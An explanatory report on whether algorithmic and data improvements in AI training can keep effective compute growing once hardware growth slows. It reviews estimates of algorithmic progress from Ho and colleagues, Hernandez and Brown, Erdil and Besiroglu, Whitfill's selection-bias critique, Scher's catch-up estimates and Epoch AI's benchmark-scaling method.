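# Can better algorithms keep effective compute growing after AI hardware growth slows?

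## Effective compute and the argument from software progress

AI developers improve their models partly by using more computing power and partly by developing software that gets more out of each operation. Researchers often combine these into one measure, effective compute, which is the computing power a developer physically uses multiplied by the efficiency gained from better software since some reference date. Both factors have grown quickly since about 2020. Many analysts expect growth in physical computing power to slow around the end of the decade, because developers will struggle to keep multiplying their chips, power and spending from today's scale. Some forecasters respond that software progress will continue anyway, so effective compute will keep growing and models will keep improving.

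Software progress means any change in algorithms, data or training technique that yields the same capability from less compute, or more capability from the same compute. Many researchers call all of it "algorithmic progress", but strictly the term covers only architectures, optimisers (the procedures that adjust a model during training) and training methods. Better data, which the term leaves out, may account for much of the gain.

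### Training, inference and scaling laws

A language model is a neural network whose behaviour depends on its parameters, adjustable numbers that often run into the billions. During pretraining, a developer sets the parameters by having the network repeatedly predict the next piece of text in a very large corpus. Post-training then adjusts the model using example answers, human ratings or problems whose solutions a computer can check. Inference is running the finished model, to answer users or do other work. All three use floating-point operations (FLOP), the additions and multiplications that chips perform, and a model's training compute is the total used to produce it. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, lists Grok 4, from Elon Musk's xAI, as the largest known training run, at about $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP. Developers often keep such figures private, so most are outside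 estimates.

A scaling law is a formula that predicts how good a model will be from its size and its training data. Researchers fit it to the results of many training runs. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, start from the version that Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022, which the field knows as the Chinchilla law:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

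$L$ is the loss, a measure of the model's error in predicting the next token (a word or fragment of a word). $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ the number of training tokens, and $E$ the loss that no amount of scale removes. The other letters are constants that researchers estimate from data. Training compute $C$ is about $6ND$ FLOP, so a developer with a fixed compute budget must trade model size against data. At the best split, $L - E$ is proportional to $C^{-k}$, where $k = \alpha\beta/(\alpha+\beta)$.

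The exponent $k$ is small. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reports 0.093 from its own small training runs and cites 0.154 for Hoffmann's. At those values, ten times more compute removes only about 20% to 30% of the error above $E$. Steady improvement therefore requires multiplying compute every year, so researchers quote growth as a factor per year or in orders of magnitude (powers of ten).

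### The compute-equivalent gain

Most software changes, such as normalising a network's internal signals differently, filtering the training text or teaching the model to use a web browser, have no obvious common measure. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) expressed each improvement they studied as a compute-equivalent gain, the amount of extra training compute that would have improved performance equally. By their non-experimental estimates, most of the post-training techniques they surveyed were worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute, although fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) typically cost under 1% as much as the original training run.

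Gundlach and colleagues give an exact definition that lets the gain vary with scale. The compute-equivalent gain of a new training method over an old one is a function $f(C)$ such that the new method, using compute $C/f(C)$, matches the performance of the old method using compute $C$.

Suppose an old method needs $10^{25}$ FLOP to reach some test score, and a new one reaches it with $2.5 \times 10^{24}$. Then $f(10^{25}) = 4$. If the gain is 4 at every scale, a developer who uses $10^{25}$ FLOP with the new method gets a model that would have needed $4 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP with the old one, so the model's effective compute is $4 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP. If the developer also has five times as many operations, effective compute rises to $2 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, which is twenty times the starting point, with a factor of 5 from hardware and a factor of 4 from software.

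The calculation changes if the gain varies with scale. Let $f$ rise from 4 at $10^{25}$ FLOP to 10 at $10^{26}$. The new method now needs only $10^{26}/10 = 10^{25}$ FLOP to match what the old method does with $10^{26}$. A developer who wants only the capability the old method reached with $10^{25}$ FLOP therefore needs 4 times less compute, while one who uses $10^{25}$ FLOP with the new method gets a model that would have taken 10 times as much compute with the old one. Researchers call an innovation scale-dependent when its gain changes with training compute, and scale-invariant when the gain stays about the same. On a graph of capability against the logarithm of compute, a scale-invariant innovation shifts the whole line to the left, and a scale-dependent one also changes its slope.

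The two ways of using a gain correspond to two measures of progress, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives separate estimates of each. Catch-up progress is the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a capability that some model already has. Frontier progress is the yearly software gain that lets the best models exceed all earlier ones at a given compute. Neil Thompson, who directs the MIT FutureTech research group and is a co-author of Ho and colleagues' study, was describing catch-up progress when he told MIT CSAIL, the university's computer science laboratory, that efficiency gains bring previously unreachable performance to more users each year. The argument that software can replace hardware growth depends on frontier progress, because matching last year's model with less compute, though useful, doesn't extend what the best models can do.

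In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. The usual accounting includes only the small model's training compute, so the efficiency gain looks very large. But according to an essay in Epoch AI's Gradient Updates newsletter, a developer that has never trained beyond $10^{25}$ FLOP can use distillation to reach its existing capabilities with less compute, but not to surpass them with the same $10^{25}$ FLOP.

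A compute-equivalent gain also depends on the task. Giving a model a browser brings an effectively infinite gain on questions about this morning's news, since no amount of extra training on last year's text would supply the answers, but it may bring almost no gain on arithmetic. Effective compute is also measured relative to an older reference method, so two careful researchers who use different baselines can report different rates of progress for the same sequence of models.

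### The expected slowdown in physical compute

Training compute for frontier language models has grown about 5× a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). Developers achieved this by running more chips in parallel, training for longer and buying better chips. Training runs have lengthened by about 1.4× a year, but Epoch AI estimates that runs longer than about nine months are uneconomical, a limit developers would reach around 2027. The performance per dollar of AI chips grows by about 1.5× a year.

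That leaves buying more chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used perhaps 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. They can therefore outgrow the industry for a few years by taking a larger share, but after that they can grow only as fast as total supply. Spending on AI chips and data centres is already approaching a trillion dollars a year, and keeping the leading developers' compute growing 4× a year from that level would mean more than doubling spending annually. Construction also takes about a year longer for each tenfold increase in scale, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) converts OpenAI's own spending forecasts into FLOP and finds that they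 imply slower compute growth from about 2028.

The timing of the slowdown is open to dispute. With its November 2026 figures, Epoch AI judged that current trends "appear set to continue through 2030", and it had earlier concluded, in *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, that training runs of $2 \times 10^{29}$ FLOP would probably be feasible by then. Even if spending stayed flat, the stock of chips would keep growing for some years, and newer chips would still be better than older ones.

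### The argument and its premises

When Ho and colleagues released their study in 2024, MIT CSAIL published an early statement of the case for software by Lukas Finnveden, a research fellow at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy who was not involved in the study. He expected compute to remain responsible for most progress as long as budgets rose at least 4× a year. But he said algorithmic progress "could make up the majority of progress if the pace of increasing investments slows".

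Finnveden's claim is about shares, and it is close to a matter of arithmetic. If compute stopped growing altogether, software would supply all the progress there was, however slow. Forecasters who expect AI to keep advancing quickly need a stronger claim about pace, which rests on four premises:

1. A model's capability depends on its effective compute.
2. Software gains multiply physical compute.
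3. Software can go on improving at its recent rate when physical compute grows slowly.
4. That rate is high enough to matter without help from hardware.

The link from effective compute to capability is partly true by definition, because researchers estimate the software multiplier from capability. It has empirical content only if a multiplier measured on one task, or at one scale, also holds for the capabilities people care about. Ho and colleagues measured word prediction, and Ho cautioned that their method doesn't capture progress on tasks such as coding and mathematics.

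Whitfill and colleagues tried a more direct check using the time horizon, a measure from the evaluation organisation METR. A model's time horizon is how long a person would need to do the software tasks that the model completes half the time. Their theory treats the horizon as a function of software efficiency times training compute, and predicts a straight line when both horizon and compute are on logarithmic scales. They used two families of openly available models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, within which the method stays nearly constant while compute varies, and estimated most of the horizons from benchmark scores. With a separate starting level for each family and benchmark, a single slope explained about 91% of the remaining variation over roughly four orders of magnitude of compute. This is decent support, but it comes from only two families, the line flattened somewhat at the top, and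 the researchers don't treat the result as decisive.

*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found that training an image classifier to the level of AlexNet, the landmark model of 2012, took 44 times fewer operations by 2019. Hardware improving at the Moore's-law rate would have become 11 times more efficient over the same years. Hernandez and Brown noted that the two gains multiply, which would make the same result roughly 480 times cheaper to reach. Multiplying is safe for one fixed level of performance. To apply the multiplier to budgets that didn't exist when it was measured, a forecaster has to assume that $f$ is constant or know how it changes. The best evidence on that comes from controlled experiments in which researchers train old and new methods side by side at several scales.

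The premise that software's pace is independent of hardware's is the most contested of the four, and it is hard to test with historical data because compute, research staff and money all grew together with software over the years that researchers have measured. Epoch AI, summarising the 2024 study, lists this overlap among the study's main limitations. Software progress could depend on hardware in two ways. Some innovations may deliver their full gains only in larger training runs, as Gundlach and colleagues argue from side-by-side experiments, so a developer whose runs stopped growing would stop getting those gains. Discovering innovations may also require compute, because researchers have to test ideas before they trust them. Evidence on this second route comes from economic models of research, which relate software gains to labour and experiment compute (the compute used to test ideas),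 and from developers who kept improving without much more compute.

Whitfill and colleagues show how much the second route could matter. In their model, experiment compute is the only input to software research, so over time software efficiency grows at a rate proportional to the growth rate of experiment compute. If experiment compute grows half as fast, software efficiency eventually does too. They chose this assumption partly because it is simple, and they acknowledge that it is contestable and that it rules out any self-sustaining acceleration through software alone.

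Judging whether the rate is high enough requires studies that compare many models released over time. Ho and colleagues' central estimate was that the pretraining compute needed for a given performance halves about every eight months, an efficiency gain of a little under 3× a year. The Gradient Updates essay estimates the current rate, including post-training, at around 10× a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×. The table combines algorithmic progress of 2×, 3× and 10× a year with three rates of hardware growth: the recent 5× a year, the 1.5× that better chips alone would give a training run with a constant budget, and zero. The percentages show the growth of effective compute, on a logarithmic scale, as a share of its growth at the recent hardware rate.

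| Software gain per year | Hardware grows 5× a year | Hardware grows 1.5× a year | Hardware stays flat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 10× | 3× (48% of recent pace) | 2× (30%) |
| 3× | 15× | 4.5× (56%) | 3× (41%) |
| 10× | 50× | 15× (69%) | 10× (59%) |

If capability rises with the logarithm of effective compute, software progress at its measured rates would make up for only part of the lost hardware growth, sustaining between a third and two thirds of the recent pace of capability gains. Matching that pace would require software to improve faster than it has so far, which some forecasters expect once AI systems do much of the research themselves.

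These figures all assume that software progress holds steady while hardware growth slows. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, software progress instead slows in proportion. If that is right, and experiment compute slows along with training compute, hardware growth of 1.5× a year would reduce the software gain from 3× to about 1.3×. Effective compute would then grow 2× a year instead of 4.5×, and progress would run at about 25% of its recent pace instead of 56%.

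## Studies of training efficiency from 2012 to 2023

Hernandez and Brown got their 44-fold figure, in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, by retraining a series of image classifiers on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and counting the operations each one needed to reach 79.1% top-5 accuracy. Top-5 accuracy is how often the correct label is among a model's five best guesses, and 79.1% is the level that their own copy of AlexNet reached. For most classifiers they used openly available code with its suggested settings. They calculated training compute by multiplying the operations per image by the number of images and by the number of epochs (full passes through the images) needed to reach the target.

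This method separates the savings from fewer epochs and from fewer operations per epoch. GoogLeNet, released in 2014, needed 11 times fewer epochs than AlexNet but about 2.6 times as many operations in each, making it 4.3 times more efficient. EfficientNet-b0, released in 2019, needed 22 times fewer epochs than AlexNet and half the operations per epoch, which gives the headline 44-fold gain. Over seven years, that is a doubling about every 16 months, or roughly 1.7× a year.

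Small choices change this number considerably. AlexNet trained for 90 epochs but had already reached 78.8% accuracy after 62, and if its developers had stopped there, Hernandez and Brown would have calculated a gain of 30× instead of 44×. The usual training recipe cuts the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) tenfold after 30 epochs, and many of the newer models passed AlexNet's accuracy at epoch 31. Making that cut gradual often raised measured efficiency by 2 to 4 times and barely changed final accuracy.

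Progress on other tasks was sometimes faster. *AI and efficiency*, OpenAI's summary of the study, reports that the transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, beat an earlier translation system three years later with 61 times less training compute. OpenAI also estimates that AlphaZero, a game-playing program, matched its predecessor at Go after one year with 8 times less compute. These few comparisons cover tasks that had attracted heavy investment, and Hernandez and Brown didn't claim that the rates would generalise. They measured only reductions in the compute needed to match an existing capability, and they thought that creating a capability for the first time usually represents more conceptual progress.

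### Why the choice of threshold matters

Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) objected in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* that the measured gain from better algorithms depends on the chosen level of accuracy. If the target is easy, an old method can reach it with somewhat more compute, so new methods look only moderately better. If the target is near the best current performance, an old method might need an arbitrarily large amount of compute, so almost all the improvement appears to come from software.

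They illustrated this with estimates for ImageNet at several levels of top-1 accuracy, the share of images for which the model's best guess is right. The compute needed to reach 60% accuracy halves every 7.7 months, compared with every 6.7 months for 80% and every 0.67 months for 88%. These estimates differ by more than a factor of ten, and the fastest would mean a roughly 250,000-fold reduction in a year, so it shouldn't be taken as a general rate of software progress.

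Their alternative was to fit one formula to many published results at once, starting from an existing dataset of 124 image classifiers. The formula treats accuracy $P$ as the product of two terms, one for effective compute and one for effective data:

$$P = \sigma(C)\,\sigma(D), \qquad C = \alpha_1 + \alpha_{\text{year}}(Y-2012) + \alpha_{\text{compute}}\ln(\text{compute})$$

$D$ has the same form as $C$, with the number of training images in place of compute. $Y$ is the year of publication, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. One year of software progress raises $C$ by $\alpha_{\text{year}}$, and doubling physical compute raises it by $\alpha_{\text{compute}}\ln 2$, so software progress is equivalent to doubling physical compute every $\ln 2 \times \alpha_{\text{compute}}/\alpha_{\text{year}}$ years. The mean estimate of this doubling time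 was about 9 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 25 months.

Erdil and Besiroglu attributed part of the gap between the 9-month and 16-month estimates to Hernandez and Brown's easy target. The easy target can't explain most of the gap, because Erdil and Besiroglu's own estimate at 60% accuracy, close to AlexNet's 63%, is 7.7 months. They also suspected that Hernandez and Brown's retrained copies of old models benefited from newer software libraries, which would make the old methods look better than they were at the time.

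According to *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024), a fitted formula in effect averages over thresholds, but it needs more data than is usually available and assumes a particular scaling law that is unlikely to be exactly right.

### The estimate for language models

Ho, Erdil, Besiroglu and colleagues applied this approach to language models. They collected results for more than 400 models, mostly from published papers, and evaluated 25 models themselves. The tests were WikiText-103 and WikiText-2, drawn from Wikipedia, and the older Penn Treebank, drawn largely from newspapers. About 231 models had the test score, publication date, parameter count and training dataset size that the analysis required. The team kept at most three models from any one paper, which removed about 50 of these.

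Their formula starts from the Chinchilla law and assumes that better software acts as though a model had more parameters and more data than it really has. Both advantages grow exponentially with the publication year $Y$, counted from a reference year $Y_0$:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = N e^{\alpha'(Y-Y_0)}, \qquad D_{\text{eff}} = D e^{\beta'(Y-Y_0)}$$

Putting these into the scaling law gives the equation that they fitted:

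$$L = A\,N^{-\alpha}e^{-\alpha_{\text{year}}t} + B\,D^{-\beta}e^{-\beta_{\text{year}}t}, \qquad t = Y - Y_0$$

Here $\alpha' = \alpha_{\text{year}}/\alpha$ and $\beta' = \beta_{\text{year}}/\beta$. The equation omits the irreducible error $E$ because the data couldn't determine its value, and including it changed the result only slightly. Effective data doubles every $T_D = (\beta/\beta_{\text{year}})\ln 2$ years, and effective parameters double every $T_N = (\alpha/\alpha_{\text{year}})\ln 2$ years. Since training compute is about $6ND$, the two growth rates add, and effective compute doubles every $T_C$ years, where $1/T_C = 1/T_N + 1/T_D$.

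In their published estimates, $\beta$ is 0.030 and $\beta_{\text{year}}$ is 0.038, so effective data grows by a factor of $e^{0.038/0.030}$, or about 3.5×, each year and doubles every 6.6 months. Effective parameters barely change, so nearly all the measured progress appears as better use of data. Ho and colleagues put little weight on that split, because the estimate for one kind of progress falls when the other rises, and only the total is reasonably stable. Refitting the formula to many random resamples of the dataset gave a median doubling time of 6.1 months for effective compute.

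The total still depends on a ratio of two small numbers. If the true $\beta$, which measures how much extra data helps when software stays the same, were twice as large, progress would be half as fast.

Ho and colleagues compared about 90 variants of the formula by how well each predicted results for models left out of the fit. The one they chose explained about 91% of the variation in the held-out results. Variants in which software changes the slope of the scaling law, instead of only adding effective parameters and data, explained 88% to 91%, so the data can't show whether the gains are scale-invariant or scale-dependent.

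Other checks changed the estimate without overturning it. Counting repeated passes over the same text as additional data shortened the doubling time to 3.0 months, and allowing for similarities between models from the same paper gave 4.5 months. Direct comparisons showed slower progress, with the compute that later models needed halving every 11.7 months for matching Megatron-LM and every 16.6 months for matching ALiBi. The researchers don't rely on these comparisons because few later models qualified and because the results, like Hernandez and Brown's, depend on the chosen level of performance.

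### The published interval and the 22,000-fold gain

The study's preprint gave a halving time of about eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. The published version kept the eight-month estimate but widened the interval to roughly 2 to 22 months, even at a lower confidence level of 90%. That interval means software could have made training anywhere from about 1.5 to 64 times more efficient each year. Ho and colleagues were sceptical of the fast end of this range.

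Most of the difference arises because the two abstracts report different estimates. The preprint's interval came from the single preferred formula, whereas the published one combines formulas with different structures and so includes uncertainty about which structure is right. The researchers also rechecked their data and corrected errors. The table compares both versions at the 95% level, using figures from Ho and colleagues' preprint and from an appendix to the published paper.

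| Estimate | Preprint | Published version |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred formula | 8.4 months (4.5 to 14.3) | 6.1 months (2.4 to 14.8) |
| Several formulas combined | 7.8 months (1.5 to 17.6) | 7.5 months (0.9 to 24.6) |

The preprint combined the ten best-performing variants, many of which could share a structure. The published version takes the best variant of each structure, which represents the disagreement between structures more fairly.

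If the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved every 7.5 months from 2014 to 2023, training efficiency would have improved about 22,000×. Physical compute grew about a million-fold over the same period, so software would account for a little over a third of the growth in effective compute on a logarithmic scale. Ho and colleagues called the 22,000× figure a naive extrapolation, since no pair of models in their data shows a gain of even 10,000×. Gundlach and colleagues later tried to reproduce a gain of this size by experiment.

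The best-known innovations account for only a small part of the gain in training efficiency. Ho and colleagues estimated that the transformer was equivalent to having 9.6 times as much compute, with a 90% interval of 4.3 to 34.5. The Chinchilla law, which led developers to train smaller models on more text, was equivalent to between 1.25 and 1.6 times as much, depending on scale. Together they account for a factor of about 15, leaving a factor of more than a thousand from everything else, including better training text. Ho and colleagues' formula can't separate improvements in data quality from improvements in how algorithms use the data.

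### Differences between laboratories

The formula also assumes that software quality depends only on the date, so that every laboratory has equally good methods in a given year. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, pointed out that this is hard to believe, and that the error could be large if laboratories with better methods tend to use more or less compute than their rivals.

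He simplified the formula to its data term and added a quantity $\epsilon$ for how much better or worse a laboratory's software is than the average for its year:

$$\ln L = \ln B - \beta \ln D - \beta_{\text{year}}(Y-Y_0) - \beta\epsilon$$

The researcher fitting the formula can't observe $\epsilon$. If the laboratories with the best software also have the biggest datasets, perhaps because good data engineering goes with good research, the estimate of $\beta$ will include some of the effect of their better software. It will then be too high, and the estimate of software progress, $\beta_{\text{year}}/\beta$, will be too low. If laboratories with better methods instead train on less data, because they can release a leading model without more, the estimate of software progress will be too high. Whitfill thinks either is possible.

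He simulated the effect using the actual dataset sizes and years from Ho and colleagues' study. With a true software growth rate of 45% a year, the estimated rate was 16.5% when the correlation between software quality and dataset size was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. The size of the error depends on how much laboratories differ, which he had to assume.

His evidence about the real direction of the bias comes from controlled experiments, which avoid this problem by keeping the software fixed. These experiments give a $\beta$ of about 0.37, compared with about 0.04 in Ho and colleagues' fit. If the experimental value is right and nothing else changes, the estimated growth rate is about nine times too high. Required compute would then halve every 6 years instead of every 8 months, and software would improve by only about 12% a year instead of nearly tripling, which would replace almost none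 of the lost hardware growth.

Whitfill presents the ninefold figure as a first pass, and selection bias is unlikely to explain all of it. In his simplified formula, a bias strong enough to lower $\beta$ from 0.37 to 0.04 would also have inflated $\beta_{\text{year}}$. Correcting for that would make software progress negative if datasets had grown by more than about 12% a year, and they grew much faster than that.

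Ho and colleagues had already suggested an explanation for their low exponents. About 80% of their models with known compute used between $4 \times 10^{17}$ and $10^{22}$ FLOP. In most of that range the Chinchilla law and an older scaling law with a much smaller exponent have similar slopes, so it is hard to tell from the data which law fits better. They also considered whether leaving out $E$ had lowered the exponents, but got similar values when they put it back. The similar slopes explain how the fit could give a low exponent without selection bias. They don't show that the low exponent is correct, and the estimated rate of progress depends on the exponent either way.

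Ho called Whitfill's objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" in Epoch AI's Gradient Updates essay *The least understood driver of AI progress*. He accepted that the assumption of equal software quality is false. He credited Whitfill with finding a bug in the study's code, though fixing it changed the numbers little. He still thinks software likely improves severalfold each year, partly because different methods of estimating its progress agree.

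That agreement is weaker support than it looks, because Whitfill's argument applies to almost any estimate that compares models from developers who chose their own compute. Direct comparisons of newer models in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gave a median of about 10× a year, but they ranged from 2× to 400× and the researchers considered the method quite unreliable. Whitfill would prefer experiments that assign compute or algorithms at random. Failing that, researchers could look for events that changed how much compute a developer had without affecting the quality of its software.

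### The missing counterfactual

The fitted formulas can separate software progress from compute growth only if the data include models trained with unusually little or unusually much compute for their year. Such models are scarce because developers all increased their compute at similar rates. In the discussion of *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, an online post about the ImageNet study, one of the researchers said that more such models would help the analysis substantially. He added that training new ones isn't a simple fix, because techniques designed for large models often do worse than older methods at small scale.

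The more important gap is in evidence about old methods at large scale. To measure what a 2023 method gains over a 2014 method at $10^{25}$ FLOP, researchers would need a 2014-style model trained with at least that much compute, and nobody has trained one close to that size. Ho likewise points out that there is no record of what would have happened if OpenAI had scaled GPT-4 up tenfold with the techniques available at the time. The estimate from the fitted formula relies on extending the old method's curve, so it depends on the exponents that Whitfill disputes.

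The data from Ho and colleagues also include no period in which leading developers kept working on software while their compute stood still, because physical compute for the largest models was doubling about every six months throughout the period they studied. They tested whether the rate of software progress had changed between 2016 and 2020 and found a pronounced difference only at the start of 2017, after which progress was faster. They cautioned that they had too little data to detect smaller changes.

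## Comparisons of recent models: catching up and advancing the frontier

Ho and colleagues' data end in 2023 and measure how well models predict text. Studies of newer models use benchmark scores instead, and their estimates of software progress range from about 3× to 60× a year. Part of that spread is noise, and the rest comes from some studies measuring catch-up progress while others measure frontier progress.

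Let $F(c,t)$ be the least training compute with which any model available at date $t$ reaches capability $c$. For a capability that some model already has at $t$, catch-up progress over the following year is $F(c,t)/F(c,t+1)$. To define frontier progress, let $B$ be the largest amount of training compute in use at $t$, and suppose that a year later a developer uses $B$ again with newer methods and gets a more capable model. If the older methods would have needed $B'$ to reach that capability, frontier progress is $B'/B$. With good data on compute, researchers can observe catch-up progress directly because all the models involved exist, but they have to infer frontier progress because nobody trained a model with the older methods at $B'$.

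Suppose last year's best model used $10^{26}$ FLOP and scored 50 on some index, and that each tenfold increase in compute added 10 points with last year's methods. This year a small developer reaches 50 with $5 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, so catch-up progress is 20×. The leading developer uses $10^{26}$ FLOP again and scores 53. Last year's methods would have needed about twice the compute to gain those 3 points ($10^{0.3} \approx 2$), so frontier progress is only about 2×. If the 20-fold gain had carried over to the largest run, the leading developer would have scored 63.

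Efficiency gains in reaching an existing capability level may not carry over to advancing the frontier, for several reasons. The first model to reach a level has often used far more compute than it needed. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and matched its performance with roughly a fifth of the training compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* uses this example to warn against naive comparisons, since extrapolating it would imply that efficiency improves by a factor of $5^{12}$, or about 240 million, per year. Later developers also know that the level is reachable, often have some idea of how to reach it, and, most importantly, can learn from the stronger model itself.

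### Distillation

A small model training on ordinary text gets only the one actual next word at each point. A larger model can provide more information, such as its probabilities for every possible next word, or clean worked solutions to any problem the developer chooses. The small model therefore needs less data and less compute to reach a given level. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the capabilities of the language model BERT with 40% fewer parameters, and its training took 3% as much compute as BERT's. Ho, in the Epoch AI essay *The least understood driver of AI progress*, describes this as a thirty- to forty-fold reduction. The reduction applies only if BERT already exists, since training both models takes 103% of BERT's compute.

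Distillation doesn't improve the best model a developer can train with its largest budget, because a model of the same size trained on the teacher's outputs is only about as good as the teacher. A leading model can still benefit from distillation if its developer has a larger model. Ho thinks there is some chance that o3, an OpenAI model, learned partly from the larger GPT-4.5. If so, o3's capability would depend on the training compute of both models.

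### Scher's estimate of catch-up progress

Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, measured catch-up progress from 2023 to 2025 in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). He used Epoch AI's estimates of training compute and scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For scores five points apart on the index, he selected the models that reached each score with less compute than any earlier model. He then fitted a straight line to the logarithm of their compute against their release dates. The slope gives the yearly fall in required compute.

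Scher's main dataset had 68 models, and each line used two to eight of them. The rates ranged from about 2× a year at a score of 50 to about 30,000× at 45. The median was 16×, so required compute halved every 2.9 months. He also averaged the logarithms of the rates, weighting each score level by how much he trusted it, and got 57×, or a halving every two months. Leaving out the 45-point level lowers that average to about 25×.

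The 45-point line begins with xAI's Grok 3. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached the same level with roughly a tenth of the compute, by Epoch AI's estimates. This difference does not mean that training became ten times more efficient in that week.

A critic of the analysis argued that Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B drove the whole result. Both are widely thought to have made up for inefficient methods with large amounts of compute, so any reasonably efficient successor would look like a big advance. When Scher reran the analysis without them, the weighted average fell from 57× to 44× and the median stayed at 16×. He also noted that the levels at 30, 35 and 40, whose lines contain neither model, gave between 16× and 26×. The critic conceded that the two models weren't the main driver, though losing nearly a quarter of the weighted average by dropping two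 models is still a sign of fragility.

The critic's other suggestion holds up better. It was to report one rate for catching up with Llama or Grok and another for catching up with the GPT, Claude and Gemini models. Training GPT-4 took about $2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP. DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, beat it on several benchmarks 21 months later with about $3.4 \times 10^{24}$. That is a rate of at least 2.7× a year, and the true rate is higher by an amount that depends on how much better DeepSeek-V3 was. Such comparisons are rare because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google disclose little about compute. For example, OpenAI's o1 may have reached Grok 3's level earlier and with less compute, but Scher had no usable compute estimate for it. Including it would have flattened Scher's line for that level.

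Scher acknowledges that his method is also biased because it selects the model with the lowest estimated compute at each level. An underestimate can therefore set the trend, while an overestimate usually drops out. Early versions of the analysis gave rates around 200× until he corrected a few entries. GPT-4 is also the first model in his data to reach 5, 10, 15 and 20 points, although weaker models with unknown compute had probably already passed the lowest of those levels.

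Newer models also shift some of the compute from training to running. Scher compared Qwen2.5-72B with Qwen3-30B-A3B, which the Chinese company Alibaba released about seven and a half months later. The newer model scored higher with one-eleventh of the training compute. But it is a reasoning model, trained to work through a problem at length before answering, and it wrote about seven times as many tokens to complete the index. Scher thinks the extra tokens matter little, because running a model on a single task usually costs little. They matter more when estimating how much a fixed stock of chips can do, since those chips have to run the models as well as train them.

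Scher's overall estimate for the coming year was 20×, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×. He and the critic also each forecast the least compute a model would need to match DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp a year after its September 2025 release. Scher's forecast implied a 20-fold fall in compute, and the critic's about a 13-fold fall. They disagreed more about what the number would mean, because the critic expected benchmark scores to overstate the abilities of newer models, whose developers had tuned them for those tests.

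### Putting benchmarks on one scale

A benchmark is informative for only a year or two before the best models get nearly everything right, so no single test covers a long run of models. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind dealt with this by estimating the capability of models and the difficulty of benchmarks together. Their formula for the score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ is

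$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big)$$

$C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty, $\alpha_b$ is how sharply scores rise with capability, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. If one model was run on benchmarks 1 and 2 and another on benchmarks 2 and 3, their results on benchmark 2 put both models and all three benchmarks on the same scale. The formula was fitted to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, with WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, as the zero point. GPT-4's estimated capability was 1.60 and GPT-5's was 2.65. The best models gained about 0.55 units a year.

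To separate software from compute, they assumed that capability rises in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute $F_m$:

$$C_m = k \ln F_m + b_m$$

The slope $k$ measures how much extra compute helps when the method stays the same, and $b_m$ measures the quality of the software. They estimated $k$ from three families of Llama models, since Meta trained the models in each family at different sizes with nearly the same recipe, and got an average of 0.168. They then calculated $b_m$ for models that advanced the state of the art on release, excluding those they believed to be distilled, and found that it rose by 0.297 a year. The yearly efficiency gain is $e^{0.297/0.168}$, or about 6×.

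Because $k$ is small and is in the denominator of an exponent, modest changes in it change the answer a lot. The table shows the main estimate and several alternatives. Every row covers models at the frontier of capability except the last, which covers all models with compute data. The value of $k$ in that row follows from the other two figures.

| How the researchers estimated $k$ | $k$ | Software gain, units a year | Efficiency gain a year |
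|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 models | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5× (2 to 10) |
| Llama 2 models | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4× (1 to 10) |
| Llama 3.1 models | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20× (7 to 50) |
| Average of the three families | 0.168 | 0.297 | 6× (1 to 50) |
| All models with compute data, ignoring release date | 0.22 | 0.21 | 2.7× (1.1 to 6.5) |
| One regression on compute and release date together | about 0.12 | 0.37 | 20× (7 to 40) |

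The regression that gives 20× estimates the effects of compute and time together, across all the models. Compute and software both improved steadily over these years, so there is little basis for separating their effects. The regression happens to estimate a small effect for compute, about the same as the estimate from the Llama 3.1 models, and attributes the rest of the gain to software. The estimate that ignores release dates errs in the opposite direction, because later models had both more compute and better software, so $k$ includes some of the software gain.

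The researchers' median of 10× comes from direct observation and doesn't use $k$. They grouped models of similar capability and tracked the lowest compute used in each group, much as Scher did, so it measures catch-up progress. They trust it less than the 6× figure because so few models in each group set new records for low compute. Scher thinks the 10× figure is the more reliable one, since the 6× figure depends on a slope estimated from just 12 models. Both objections are fair, and neither method has enough data.

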